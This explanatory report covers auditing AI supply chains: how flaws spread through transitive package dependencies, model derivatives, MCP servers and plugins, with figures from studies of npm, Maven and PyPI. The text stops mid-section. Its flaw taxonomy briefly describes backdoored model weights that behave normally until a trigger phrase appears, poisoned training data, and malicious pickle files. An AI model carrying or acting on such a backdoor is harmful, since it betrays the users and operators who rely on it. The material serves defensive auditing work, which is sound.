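# Auditing the AI supply chain for flaws inherited through indirect dependencies

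## Packages, models, tools and the dependencies between them

An AI supply chain is the set of outside components that go into an AI system. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) divides the supply chain for applications of large language models (the text-generating models behind chatbots) into four parts: software libraries, datasets, models and the application itself. Developers download most of these parts, and each download also brings in work by people the developer never chose. An audit traces the components and checks them for known flaws.

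Ordinary software has long inherited flaws through indirect dependencies. Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, affected many programs, including some whose developers had never chosen to use Log4j. AI systems inherit flaws in the same way because they run on ordinary libraries. They also inherit flaws from models and tools, but those dependencies work differently.

For an auditor, a component is anything that goes into a deployed system, such as a package, model, dataset or tool. A dependency is a link from one component to another that it needs or came from.

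### Packages

A package is a bundle of code that its authors publish for others to reuse. Each release is a snapshot of the project with its own version number. Python users download a package as a versioned archive file, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Glossary*. Public registries host packages, and two of the largest are the Python Package Index (PyPI) and npm, for JavaScript. In September 2023, npm held nearly four million packages in more than 36 million versions, according to the snapshot that Robinson, Ikram and colleagues (2026) sampled in *Original Sin of npm*.

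Most packages depend on other packages. Each package lists the ones it requires by name, usually with a range of versions. For example, `foo>=1.3` means any release of foo from 1.3 onwards. An installer picks a release that fits, reads that release's own requirements, and repeats the process until it has every package needed. Unless the developer has pinned every package to an exact version, two installations a week apart can install different code.

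Robinson and colleagues give a small real case from npm. The package dom-typer requires @babel/polyfill, and @babel/polyfill requires regenerator-runtime:

dom-typer → @babel/polyfill → regenerator-runtime

The package dom-typer has a direct dependency on @babel/polyfill, which its developers declared, and a transitive dependency on regenerator-runtime, which is included only because another package requires it.

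A component's depth is the number of links on the shortest path to it from a deployed system. If dom-typer is the deployed system, @babel/polyfill is at depth one and regenerator-runtime is at depth two. If the deployed system is instead a web shop that uses dom-typer, dom-typer is at depth one and the other two packages are at depths two and three. If dom-typer also required regenerator-runtime directly, its depth from dom-typer would fall to one, even though the longer path would still exist.

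Suppose someone finds a flaw in regenerator-runtime and publishes an advisory, a public record that names the affected component and its affected versions. If dom-typer pulls in one of those versions, dom-typer and the flaw form an exposure, which is a pair of one deployed system and one flaw joined by at least one dependency path. Five paths from dom-typer to the same flaw count as one exposure, and two flaws in the same package count as two.

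An indirect dependency on a flawed package may be harmless, because the flawed code may never run. Mir, Keshani and Proksch (2023), in *On the Effect of Transitivity and Granularity on Vulnerability Propagation*, give an example in which package A depends on B, B depends on C, and the flaw is in a single function of C called `Zeta()`. A's main function starts a chain of calls that passes through B and reaches `Zeta()`. If B used only other parts of C, `Zeta()` would still be on the machine, but A would never run it.

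Package-level reach means the flawed component is somewhere in the system's dependencies, whether or not the system uses the flawed part. Function-level reach means a chain of function calls leads from the system's code to the vulnerable function. Mir and colleagues hold that counting at the package level greatly inflates the number of affected projects. Counting at the function level takes more work because the auditor must map the function calls across every package in the chain and know which function contains the flaw, while many advisories name only the package.

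### Models and their derivatives

A model consists mainly of weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training until the model performs its task. Pretraining learns the weights from scratch on a large dataset. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) points out that this takes so many resources that only a few organisations do it. Everyone else starts from a pretrained model. A pretrained model that others build on is called a base model, and what they make from it is a derivative. People share these models mostly on the website Hugging Face. *modelDNA* (2026), which describes a method for working out a model's ancestry from its weights, reports that the site hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026.

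There are five common ways to make a derivative.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing model on a smaller dataset, such as a set of medical questions. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights and produces a complete new model that runs without the base model's files.

An adapter is a small set of weights trained in addition to a base model's own weights, which stay frozen. LoRA is a widely used method for training adapters. The serving software has to load an adapter together with the exact base model it was trained with, and Cesarano and Monperrus warn that any other version gives undefined behaviour.

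Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer digits of precision, so the model needs less memory and runs faster. This rounding changes the weights slightly, which can measurably reduce accuracy on tasks that need exact arithmetic. The quantised copy often has the same name as the original.

Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models, for example by averaging them, with no further training. A merged model can therefore inherit a flaw from any of its parent models.

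Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. The student depends on the teacher and on the dataset used for the imitation, but it copies none of the teacher's weights.

Opinions differ on whether a distilled model counts as derived from its teacher. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, instructed annotators to count a model as derived only if it takes another model's weights; sharing an architecture or code is not enough. Hugging Face's `base_model` metadata field lets authors name a parent model, and its *Model Cards* page lists four relations for that field (fine-tune, adapter, quantised version and merge), which do not include distillation. An auditor has reason to count distilled models as derived, since a student trained to behave like its teacher may also pick up the teacher's bad behaviour.

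Models form chains as packages do. Ma and colleagues trace cases in which one model is a fine-tune of a second, which is a fine-tune of a third. An application that runs the newest model has it at depth one, its parent at depth two and the original at depth three. A package needs its dependency every time it runs, as does an adapter, but a fully fine-tuned model runs without its parent. If the publisher withdraws or corrects the parent, the fine-tuned model keeps its existing weights until someone remakes it.

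Dependency records are also weaker for models than for packages. Installers need a list of a package's dependencies, so package authors have to declare most of them. A model's author does not have to name the parent model, and *modelDNA* describes the `base_model` field as optional, unverified and often absent. Ma and colleagues found library dependencies fairly easy to read from requirements files, but for models and datasets they had to rely largely on what authors had chosen to write.

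### Agents, plugins and tool servers

An AI agent is a system that takes actions as well as producing text. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards agency NIST defines an agent system as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools to take a range of discretionary actions. The tools might search a database, edit a file or send a message.

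A tool server is a program that offers such actions to an agent. The usual interface is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the project (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The AI application connects to one or more servers, gets a list of tools from each, and passes the combined list to the model. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* explains that a server can run on the user's own machine or on someone else's. An auditor can inspect the packages that a local server depends on, but the operator of a remote server may disclose nothing about its packages.

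A plugin is an installable bundle that adds abilities to an agent. In August 2026 a group including GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI published a common format for plugins. According to GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026), one plugin can hold both MCP servers and skills, such as a runbook for deploying software. Plugins can also depend on other plugins. Anthropic's *Plugins reference*, for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a field for listing these dependencies, with optional versions. Installing one plugin can therefore bring in a second plugin, its MCP server, and all the packages that server depends on.

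This is already how real attacks arrive. On 24 March 2026 an attacker published a malicious release of litellm, a Python package that lets a program use models from many providers. An engineer at the company FutureSearch had the code editor Cursor open, and Cursor started an MCP server on the engineer's machine. The server required litellm without pinning a version, so the launcher fetched the newest release, which was only minutes old. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* stresses that nobody had to trick a language model. Counted from the editor, the server was at depth one and litellm at depth two:

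Cursor → MCP server → litellm

Agents also create run-time links, which no file declares. For example, an agent may read a web page with one tool and pass the text to another that sends email. Neither tool requires the other, and the link exists only because the agent made it during that task.

### Three kinds of flaw

"Flaw" here covers three kinds of problem that an auditor has to distinguish. NIST already separates weaknesses that agents share with all software, such as faulty authentication, from those that come from the model, such as poisoned training data and deliberate backdoors. Model files are a third category, because a file can compromise the computer that opens it even if the model inside behaves perfectly.

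Vulnerable library code is a familiar kind of inherited flaw. Ma and colleagues cite CVE-2024-3660, a flaw in the machine-learning library Keras that allowed attackers to inject arbitrary code. Such a flaw spreads through package dependencies to every system that installs an affected version, and it does harm where something calls the faulty function. A corrected release spreads through the same dependencies if the version ranges they specify allow it. Malicious releases, like the one of litellm, also spread this way, but some run as soon as Python starts, without a call from the system's own code.

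A dangerous model file runs code when someone loads it, usually because it uses pickle, a standard Python format for saving objects. The machine-learning library PyTorch has long used pickle for weights. Python follows the instructions in a pickle file to rebuild the saved object, so an attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or install other software. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) note in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* that such a file poses little practical risk if nobody loads it.

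Dangerous code in a model file reaches anyone who downloads the file and anyone who uses an adapter that loads it. It may not reach models fine-tuned from the original, because saving a fine-tuned model normally writes a new file. Nguyen and colleagues looked at 24 models fine-tuned from lxyuan/distilbert-student, a popular text classifier that a security scanner had flagged for this problem. Four had moved to safetensors, a format that stores the weights without executable instructions, and the rest had kept the older format. Several set off warnings, but nobody had scanned most of them. The older format can contain dangerous code, but its use doesn't prove that a model inherited any from its parent.

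A weakness in the weights is a flaw in how the model behaves. Someone may have planted examples in the training data so that the model recommends insecure code, or trained in a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, nobody can infer the behaviour of trained weights from inspection alone, whereas a reader can work out what a script or configuration file does from its contents. Fine-tuned, quantised and merged models can inherit the weakness, though each change may also dilute or remove it. Distillation can also pass it on if it shows in the outputs that the student model learns to imitate.

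Because flaws reach a system by different routes, fixing one kind can leave the others in place. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors removes instructions hidden in the file but preserves a backdoor in the weights, which the conversion doesn't change. Updating Keras doesn't change a poisoned model either. An auditor who follows only package links won't find the base model that a system's model was derived from.

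### The audit question

The audit asks which deployed systems a given flaw reaches, and how many of them a check of direct dependencies would miss. A direct check covers what the system's own developers named: the packages in their requirements file, the model they load, the tool servers they configured. It finds exposures at depth one and nothing further down. For any one flaw, then:

share missed = systems with the flawed component at depth two or more ÷ systems with it at any depth

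Suppose a company has ten deployed systems and one package has a flaw. Two systems list the package as a direct dependency, four receive it through a tool server or another library, and four do not contain it. At the package level, the flaw affects six systems, and a check of direct dependencies misses four of them, or two thirds. If closer study shows that only three of the six can call the faulty function, the company has fewer urgent repairs, and the share missed may rise or fall depending on which three they are.

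In ordinary software, checking only direct dependencies can miss a large share of the affected packages. Mir and colleagues examined Maven, the main registry for Java, and found about 1.1 million packages with a known vulnerability somewhere among their dependencies. Only 31% of these had one in a direct dependency, so a direct check would have missed the other 69%. AI systems also depend on many packages. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects of the sort used to run AI systems in production, and its 4,664 declared dependencies led to 11,508 transitive packages.

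The same sum is easy to write down for models but much less reliable, because it leaves out links that nobody recorded. A base model with few known descendants may have many more whose developers did not record the link.

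## How much exposure lies beyond direct dependencies in software

Package registries record most of the links between packages, so researchers can count how many packages inherit a known flaw and how deep it sits. They usually study flaws in general rather than one at a time. Among packages with at least one flawed dependency, they calculate the deep-only share, which is the fraction whose flawed dependencies are all indirect. A developer who checked only direct dependencies would wrongly conclude that these packages were clean.

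### Maven, by package and by function

Mir and colleagues measured both package-level and function-level reach in Maven. Their sample was about 3 million package versions from some 200,000 projects, released between September 2021 and September 2022. They collected 1,306 security reports, identified the versions each report covered, and resolved the full set of dependencies for every version in the sample. The analysis took about two months on a 128-core server.

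Of the package versions, 40% had a known flaw somewhere among their dependencies. The paper rounds this to 1.1 million versions, though its detailed counts total about 1.19 million. Only 369,000 of them had a flawed direct dependency. The other 69%, as already mentioned, had flaws only in their indirect dependencies.

To measure exposure at the function level, the researchers treated the functions changed by each flaw's fix as vulnerable, then searched for a chain of calls from each package version to one of those functions. They found such a chain for about 14,000 versions, which is 1.2% of the versions with a flawed dependency and less than 0.5% of the sample. Direct dependencies accounted for about 56% of the 14,000 (another passage in the paper gives 53%), and the first three levels of dependencies for 94%. About 44% were therefore exposed only through indirect dependencies, well below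 the 69% at the package level.

The share falls because code deeper in the dependency chain is less likely to run. The study's counts imply that about 2% of the versions with a flawed direct dependency could call the flawed code in it, compared with at most about 0.8% of the roughly 820,000 versions whose only flaws lay deeper. To reach a deeper flaw, a chain of calls has to pass through every dependency on the path, and most projects use little of the code they install. Mir and colleagues cite earlier work on Java which found that, for 60% of libraries, other projects call at most 2% of the available functions.

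The 1.2% figure is rough. It probably misses some reachable flaws, because a flaw counts at the function level only if the researchers could find its fix. It may also include some unreachable flaws, because their map of function calls deliberately includes calls that may never happen.

Mir and colleagues also asked whether an analysis could stop at depth three to save time. Packages with three levels of dependencies had a median of 24 dependencies, while those with six or more levels had a median of 147. Stopping at depth three would make the analysis of the largest packages about six times faster but miss about 6% of the affected versions. The researchers consider that acceptable for some purposes but say it may be too much for security-sensitive work.

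### Newer Maven figures

Nachuma, Hossan and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Dependency Risks*, used a snapshot of Maven from August 2024. They took only the latest release of each package, 635,003 in all, and followed transitive dependencies for up to three levels. Their results were:

- 31.39% of releases had a flaw in a direct dependency.
- 62.89% had a flaw in a transitive dependency.
- 29.32% had both, and these releases are also in the first two figures.
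- 35.04% had neither.

About 65% of the releases therefore had a flawed dependency, and about 34% had one only at depth two or more. So 52% of the affected releases had flaws only at that depth, compared with 69% in the earlier study.

The newer study found only deep flaws in 34% of all packages, compared with 27% in the sample of Mir and colleagues. These packages still made up a smaller share of those with any flaw, because many more packages had a flaw at depth one (31% against 12%).

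Differences in method could explain much of that rise. Mir and colleagues studied a single year's releases, so every project in their sample had a recent release. An abandoned package's latest release may be many years old and still require library versions from that time. The newer study also had two more years of advisories to match against. With more known flaws, a package is more likely to have at least one in a direct dependency, which removes it from the deep-only group.

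Limiting the analysis to three levels made little difference to this count. When Nachuma and colleagues stopped at two levels, the share of releases with a transitive flaw fell from 62.89% to 60.20%. Most packages with a flaw at the third level already had another at a shallower level.

*The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025) used the same August 2024 snapshot but included older releases. Of 4,095,768 releases, 1% had a flaw in their own code and another 46.8% inherited one from a dependency. The paper calls these "direct" and "transitive" vulnerabilities, so "direct" here means a flaw in the release itself, not in one of its direct dependencies. The 46.8% includes flaws in direct dependencies as well as deeper ones, so it doesn't measure what a check of direct dependencies would miss.

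The same caution applies to a figure from Google's Open Source Insights team, which maps dependencies across several registries. In *After the Advisory*, Ringland and Wetter report that advisories name about 0.4% of package versions as flawed, while another 33% depend on a flawed package, either directly or transitively.

Ul Haq and colleagues separate the first two levels in another count. For each of the 1,411 Maven packages with known flaws, they counted the releases that depend on it. The average was 17,993 dependents at depth one and 142,948 at depth two, about eight times as many. These averages are a better guide to the shape of the network than to real exposure. The count starts from the flawed package as a whole, so it may include dependents that use a safe version. It also counts the same release many times, since 1,411 times 142,948 is about 200 million and the full snapshot held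 only 14.5 million releases.

### npm and RubyGems

Early research on npm looked only at direct dependents, including a 2018 study of 399 flaws by Decan, Mens and Constantinou. *On the Impact of Security Vulnerabilities in the npm and RubyGems Dependency Networks* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to indirect dependents and to RubyGems, the Ruby package registry. It also compared registry packages with finished software that uses them, which is important for an audit.

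Using data from early 2020, the researchers matched 2,786 flaws recorded by the security company Snyk against the latest releases of 842,697 packages with run-time dependencies. They did the same for 24,593 popular GitHub projects that use packages from the two registries but are not published there, such as the text editor Atom and the forum software Discourse.

In npm, 42.1% of packages had a flawed dependency at some depth, and 15.7% had a flawed direct dependency. In RubyGems, the figures were 39% and 17.8%. Of the packages with any flawed dependency, about 63% in npm and 54% in RubyGems were therefore exposed only through indirect dependencies.

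The GitHub projects had more flaws overall than the packages, but checking only direct dependencies would have caught a larger share of the affected projects. Among projects using npm, 79% had a flawed dependency and 47% had a flawed direct dependency, so about 41% of the affected projects had flaws only in indirect dependencies. Among those using RubyGems, the figures were 74.1% and 54%, which puts that share at about 27%. Applications declare more dependencies themselves, so they have more chances of a flaw in a direct dependency. The npm projects had about 11 direct dependencies each, compared with about five for npm packages.

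A company's deployed systems resemble these projects more than they resemble registry packages. The percentages from registry studies may therefore overstate how many systems a direct check would wrongly pass as clean, but they don't overstate how many flaws it would miss. About 70% of the npm projects and 66% of the RubyGems projects had at least one flaw at depth two or more, whether or not they also had one at depth one. If a project has one direct flaw and ten deeper ones, a direct check flags the project but misses the ten deeper flaws.

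The difference is large when the count is of flawed dependencies instead of affected packages. The npm packages in the study had about 153,000 flawed direct dependencies and 1.23 million flawed indirect ones, so 89% were indirect. In RubyGems about 76% were. (The study gives the direct figures as percentages, from which these counts follow.)

In npm and RubyGems, an individual indirect dependency was less likely to have a known flaw than a direct one. The rates were 1.9% for indirect dependencies and 4.2% for direct ones in npm, and 6.3% and 9% in RubyGems. Most flawed dependencies are still indirect, because most dependencies are indirect. Only about one in 19 npm dependencies was direct. The npm package formcore had a flawed dependency at depth 16.

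In the newest large study of npm, Robinson and colleagues drew 1.5 million package names at random from the September 2023 snapshot and removed about 400,000 that were no longer available or were deprecated or malicious. They examined the default or latest version of the remaining 1,077,946 packages and found that 21.6% had at least one known flaw in their dependency networks.

Robinson and colleagues' figure is about half the 42.1% that Zerouali and colleagues found, but much of the gap arises because the older study excluded packages with no dependencies. Nearly 39% of the packages in the newer sample had none, and excluding them raises the newer figure to about 34%. The studies also used different lists of flaws. Zerouali and colleagues had 2,118 for npm, about a fifth of them deliberately malicious packages, while Robinson and colleagues matched about 1,500. Because of these differences,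 the two results can't show whether npm became safer.

Robinson and colleagues do not separate exposure through direct dependencies from exposure through deeper ones. They report that the affected packages have the most dependencies four to six levels down, but this counts all dependencies, so it doesn't show how deep the flaws are.

### How deep Log4Shell was

A week after Log4Shell, a well-known flaw in Log4j, was disclosed, Google (2021) surveyed every version of every package in Maven Central, the main Maven repository. It found 35,863 packages with at least one affected version, more than 8% of the repository. About 7,000 depended directly on the affected Log4j code. In over 80% of the affected packages, the flaw was more than one level down. Google put the majority at five levels and some at nine, counting to the first place Log4j appeared among a package's dependencies.

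Google later cut its count of affected packages to just over 17,000, or about 4% of the repository. The original advisory had listed both log4j-core and log4j-api, but an update clarified that only log4j-core had the flaw. Ringland and Wetter, writing more than six months after the disclosure, put the number of direct dependents at around 4,000. By those figures, checking only direct dependencies would have missed about 76% of the affected packages, so the correction halved the total but barely changed the share missed. Google's counts by level are based on the original, larger total.

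Log4Shell also shows the risk of stopping an audit at depth three. Nachuma and colleagues missed few flawed packages by stopping there because they were looking for packages with any flaw, and most packages with a very deep flaw also had a shallower one. But an auditor responding to a new advisory has to find one particular flaw. For Log4Shell, a search that stopped at depth three would have missed most of the affected packages in Google's first count.

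### A few packages account for most exposure

Log4Shell was unusually widespread. According to Google, the average advisory for Maven Central affects 2% of its packages, while the median advisory affects less than 0.1%. The average is much higher because a few flaws affect a large share of packages.

The same pattern appears in npm and RubyGems. Of the 1,672 npm packages with a known flaw in the study by Zerouali and colleagues, 60% had no dependents in the data, but one affected 213,851 other packages, about two thirds of the npm packages with a flawed dependency. In RubyGems, one package affected 60% of those with a flawed dependency. The median flawed package affected about 20 others in each registry.

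In the newer npm data, Robinson and colleagues counted 2,150,104 instances of flaws across all the dependency networks. Seven flaws made up a quarter of the instances, and 23 made up half. The same flaw can count several times for one package, so there are more instances than exposures. The most common flaw, CVE-2023-44270, accounted for 8.34% of instances, or about 179,000, but affected only 24,882 packages.

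Robinson and colleagues calculated what would happen if the most frequent flaws were removed. Removing the top 20 would help two thirds of the affected packages but leave only 16% of them with no known flaws, because most had others as well. Removing the top 200 would leave about 74% with none.

The ranking also depends on whether the count is by package or by function. Mir and colleagues listed the ten flaws that affected the most Maven versions. Three of them show how far the two counts can diverge:

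| Flaw | Library | Versions with the flawed library | Versions that could call the flawed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2020-36518 | jackson-databind | 233,430 | 1,153 |
| CVE-2022-24823 | netty-codec-http | 142,177 | 90 |
| CVE-2018-1000632 | dom4j | 47,820 | 1,438 |

Of the ten flaws, the one in dom4j is the largest at the function level, which counts the versions that could call the flawed code. At the package level, it affects only a fifth as many versions as the flaw in jackson-databind. An auditor who ranked the flaws by package-level counts would put netty-codec-http well above dom4j, although 16 times as many versions could call the flawed code in dom4j as in netty-codec-http.

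The ten package-level counts sum to 786,921, which the paper reports as 66.1% of all affected versions. The true share is lower if any version had two of the ten flaws, because the sum includes that version twice.

Popularity does not make a library safer. Ul Haq and colleagues sorted Maven packages into four groups by number of dependents and found slightly more flaws in the most-used group than in the least-used. Their counts include inherited flaws, so they do not measure how well the maintainers write code. Even so, choosing widely used libraries is no substitute for checking what those libraries depend on.

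### Differences between languages

Results from Java and JavaScript may not carry over to other languages, because registries differ in how many packages each declared dependency brings with it. In *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?*, Arafat (2025) compared 50 popular projects from each of ten registries, calculating each project's ratio of transitive to direct dependencies and averaging the ratios by registry. Maven had by far the highest average, at 24.7. Go averaged 4.5, npm and RubyGems 4.3 each, PyPI 1.5, and Cargo, the registry for Rust, just under 1.

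One Java project in the paper declares eight dependencies and ends up with 127 packages. One of the eight, a starter kit for web applications, brings in 47 others.

The averages are uncertain because they cover only 50 projects per registry. A few extreme projects pull up the Maven figure, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 11.8 to 40.9. The npm figure also depends on what counts as a dependency. Arafat included packages that developers need only for writing and testing software. Zerouali and colleagues left these out, and their totals give about 18 indirect dependencies for every direct one in npm, four times Arafat's ratio. For RubyGems, the two studies nearly agree. Arafat's finding that npm brings in far fewer extra packages than Maven may therefore be partly due to how dependencies were counted.

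A higher ratio of indirect to direct dependencies doesn't always mean more exposure. In the data of Zerouali and colleagues, this ratio was about four times as high for npm packages as for RubyGems packages, but the share of packages with a flawed dependency was similar, at 42.1% for npm and 39% for RubyGems. This was partly because an indirect dependency in RubyGems was more than three times as likely to have a known flaw as one in npm.

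In *A Comprehensive Study on the Impact of Vulnerable Dependencies on Open-Source Software*, Indra Kumar, Sampaio and colleagues (2025) compared where flaws occur in projects written in different languages. They collected 1,042 popular GitHub projects with 49,055 releases, using data that end in 2023, and generated component lists for 841 of the projects. Flawed dependencies were mostly transitive, especially in Java, where they were spread over several levels. Go and PHP projects had a larger share of theirs at depth two (the paper's "depth 1", because it counts direct dependencies as depth zero).

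PyPI matters most for AI systems, since most machine-learning libraries are Python packages. Arafat's ratio of 1.5 suggests that Python projects inherit less from deep dependencies than Java projects do. But that ratio is based on 50 popular packages and measures dependencies, not flaws. An application that combines several large libraries could have a quite different ratio.

### Why the figures differ

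The percentages in these studies vary widely, largely because the studies measure different things. The last column of the table shows the share of affected packages or projects that a check of direct dependencies alone would miss.

| Study | What it counts | Which versions | Affected at any depth | Affected only at depth two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mir and colleagues, package level | Maven package versions with any flaw | All from one year, 2021–22 | 40% | 69% |
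| Mir and colleagues, function level | Maven package versions that can call flawed code | All from one year, 2021–22 | Under 0.5% | 44% |
| Nachuma and colleagues | Maven packages with any flaw | Latest, 2024 | 65% | 52% |
| Ul Haq and colleagues | Maven releases that inherit any flaw | Old and new, to 2024 | 46.8% | Not separated |
| Zerouali and colleagues, packages | npm / RubyGems packages with any flaw | Latest, 2020 | 42.1% / 39% | 63% / 54% |
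| Zerouali and colleagues, projects | GitHub projects using npm / RubyGems, with any flaw | Latest, 2020 | 79% / 74.1% | 41% / 27% |
| Robinson and colleagues | npm packages with any flaw | Default or latest, from a 2023 list | 21.6% | Not separated |
| Ringland and Wetter | Maven packages with Log4Shell | Any affected version, 2021 | About 4% | About 76% |

A study's choice of versions affects how much weight each package gets. Mir and colleagues counted every release in the year they studied, so a project that published 50 times had 50 times the weight of one that published once. Studies of only the latest release weight packages equally, but they include many that nobody maintains. Neither method weights packages by how many people run them.

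The share of affected packages exposed only through indirect dependencies also depends on whether a study looks for any flaw or for one in particular. The more flaws a study includes, the more likely a package is to have one in a direct dependency, so the share shrinks. This can happen even while the number of flaws in indirect dependencies grows. For a single flaw, the share depends on where the affected library usually sits in the dependency tree. Log4j is mostly a dependency of other libraries, so most exposure to it is indirect.

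Depth depends on what counts as one component. In *Vulnerable Open Source Dependencies* (2018), Pashchenko and colleagues studied the 200 Java libraries that the software company SAP used most often. They argued that packages should count as one component if the same team maintains and releases them together. Suppose an application requires one module of a web framework, and that module requires another module of the same framework, which has a flaw. An ordinary count puts the flaw at depth two. If the modules are always released together, the developer can usually fix the flaw by updating the framework, as with a direct dependency. Grouping such modules would lower the deep-only share, but the larger studies of Maven did not do this.

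## How far flaws spread among AI packages and models

Researchers have begun to measure how far flaws spread among AI packages and models, as others did for Maven and npm. Six recent studies report how many AI applications use flawed libraries, how many generations separate a derivative from its base model, and where people use models that a security scanner has flagged. None of the six reports the share of systems whose flaws are all at depth two or more, but for models, the published counts allow a rough estimate of how much a check of only direct dependencies would miss.

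### Flawed libraries in AI applications

Ma and colleagues collected 3,859 applications from Hugging Face Spaces, where developers host applications that anyone can try. They took the libraries named in each application's requirements file, traced their dependencies down to packages that have none, and checked every library against public vulnerability databases. In July 2025, 49% of the applications depended on at least one library with a known flaw. A few depended on more than 35 such libraries.

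The 49% is a share of packages and includes flaws at any depth, so it doesn't measure how many applications would have been wrongly passed as clean by checking only direct dependencies. It is well below the 79% that Zerouali and colleagues found among GitHub projects using npm. Incomplete records may explain part of the gap, because the analysis missed any library not listed in a requirements file.

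Ma and colleagues traced a dependency chain for each of these libraries and found that 46.61% of the chains were seven levels deep, with a maximum of 15. Chain length does not show where the flaws are, because an application with a seven-level chain can have its only flaw at depth one.

The requirements files listed 6,089 libraries, counting each version separately, and those libraries' dependencies added 2,773 more. About 31% of the libraries in the dataset were therefore not listed by any application. The share for a typical application is probably higher, because a library counts as listed if even one of the 3,859 applications lists it.

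Pillow, an image-handling library that isn't specific to AI, had 36 critical flaws, more than any other library in the dataset. Langchain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, was second with 24, and paddlepaddle, a machine-learning framework, was third with 20.

In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined 52 GitHub repositories of code that developers publish alongside their models. Of these, 33 had a file listing dependencies. In 25 of the 33 (75.8%), the file allowed at least one package version with a known flaw. They checked only declared dependencies, so these flaws are all at depth one.

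That percentage is higher than the 49% partly because Liu and colleagues counted a requirement such as `transformers>=4.20` as flawed if any version in the range has a flaw, even though an installer would normally pick a recent release. Exact version numbers are less ambiguous. The repository for StarCoder, a model that writes code, required tqdm 4.65.0 and transformers 4.28.1, both of which have known flaws. Across the repositories, 19.8% of the exact requirements and 28.5% of the looser ones included a flawed version.

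The sample is also small and old. Even if the 33 repositories were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 75.8% would run from roughly 59% to 87%. The average repository dates from 2021, and many contain research code that nobody runs as a product.

As in npm and Maven, a few packages accounted for most of the flaws. Liu and colleagues found 890 flaws in the packages that the 52 repositories import, and 632 of them were in TensorFlow, Django and Ansible. They also found that flaws existed for a median of 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general. All the counts and percentages above leave out flaws that have not yet been discovered.

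### Counting affected packages layer by layer

Another approach is to start from a flawed package and count the packages that depend on it. Hu, Nie and colleagues (2025) did this for packages related to large language models in *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain*. They searched PyPI and npm for terms such as "LLM" and "chatbot", which returned 54,393 packages, and used a language model and manual checks to select 13,486 of them. These packages had 28,704 dependencies on one another. The researchers then matched the packages to 180 known flaws, 148 of which came from huntr, a site that pays people to report flaws in AI software.

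For each flaw, they counted the affected packages at successive layers of the dependency graph:

| Layer | Average number of packages | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| 2 | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| 3 | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |
| 4 | 54.1 | 82 | 82 |
| 5 | 13 | 17 | 17 |

The averages can be added together only if they all cover the same flaws, and they almost certainly don't. Adding them anyway would give about 455 packages per flaw, with 98% beyond layer one, which would make a direct check look almost useless.

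The average at each layer probably covers only the flaws that reach that layer. At layer four, the median and the maximum are both 82, so at least half of the flaws in the average affect exactly 82 packages. If the average covered all 180 flaws, at least 90 of them would have to affect 82 packages at layer four. That is hard to believe, because half of the flaws affect no more than three packages at layer one, and about 93% of the dependency trees in the graph have a depth of three or less. Several flaws in one popular package would have the same dependents, which would explain why 82 is both the median and the maximum.

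Suppose, for example, that ten flaws each affect ten packages at layer one. Nine stop there, and one goes on to affect 200 packages at layer two. If the layer-two average covers only the flaw that gets there, it is 200. Adding the two averages gives 210 packages, with 95% at layer two, but the true total is 300, with 67% at layer two. To correct the real figures, an auditor would need the number of flaws behind each average, which Hu and colleagues don't give.

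The layer numbers may not match dependency depth either. Hu and colleagues label layer one "direct" and the rest "indirect". But the maximum at layer two is 1,043, the same as the number of packages they say depend directly on transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models. Unless that is a coincidence, layer two holds direct dependents and corresponds to depth one.

Their figures for individual packages are more useful. The openai library, which lets a program call OpenAI's models, had 1,891 direct dependents and about 2,485 in all. If the total includes the direct ones, about 24% were at depth two or more. The share for transformers is similar. Hu and colleagues traced one of its flaws, CVE-2023-6730, to 1,336 downstream packages. Subtracting the 1,043 direct dependents leaves 293, or 22%.

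For Log4Shell, the share at depth two or more was about 76%. The difference makes sense, because developers choose openai and transformers for their software's main job, while Log4j is usually installed as a dependency of another package. Checking direct dependencies should therefore work better for flaws in well-known AI libraries than for flaws in the ordinary libraries they depend on.

The two low shares should still be read with caution, because the graph covers only packages related to language models and misses paths that run through general-purpose software. This probably also explains why its average tree is only 1.59 levels deep, while Ma and colleagues found many chains of seven. The graph also leaves out the finished systems that use these packages. An application that installs one of the 1,043 direct dependents of transformers has transformers at depth two, unless it also requires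 transformers directly. The figure of 1,043 is for version 4.49.0 of transformers, and CVE-2023-6730 affects only versions before 4.36.0, so some of the 1,336 packages may already install a corrected release.

### How many generations models go back

For models, the nearest equivalent to a direct check is examining only the model an application loads, at depth one. How much this misses depends on how many models have recorded ancestors.

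Ma and colleagues have the best figures for models in use. Only 2,008 of their 3,859 applications listed the models they used, but those listed 2,975 different models. Of these, 42.8% were fine-tuned versions of other models, so a check of only direct dependencies would miss at least one ancestor of each. The other 57.2% had no recorded parent, but they were not necessarily trained from scratch.

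Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped family trees across the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. Counting only fine-tuning, they found 191,072 pairs of parent and child, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. A model has at most one parent in these counts, so each chain of a given length ends in a different model. The shares follow by division:

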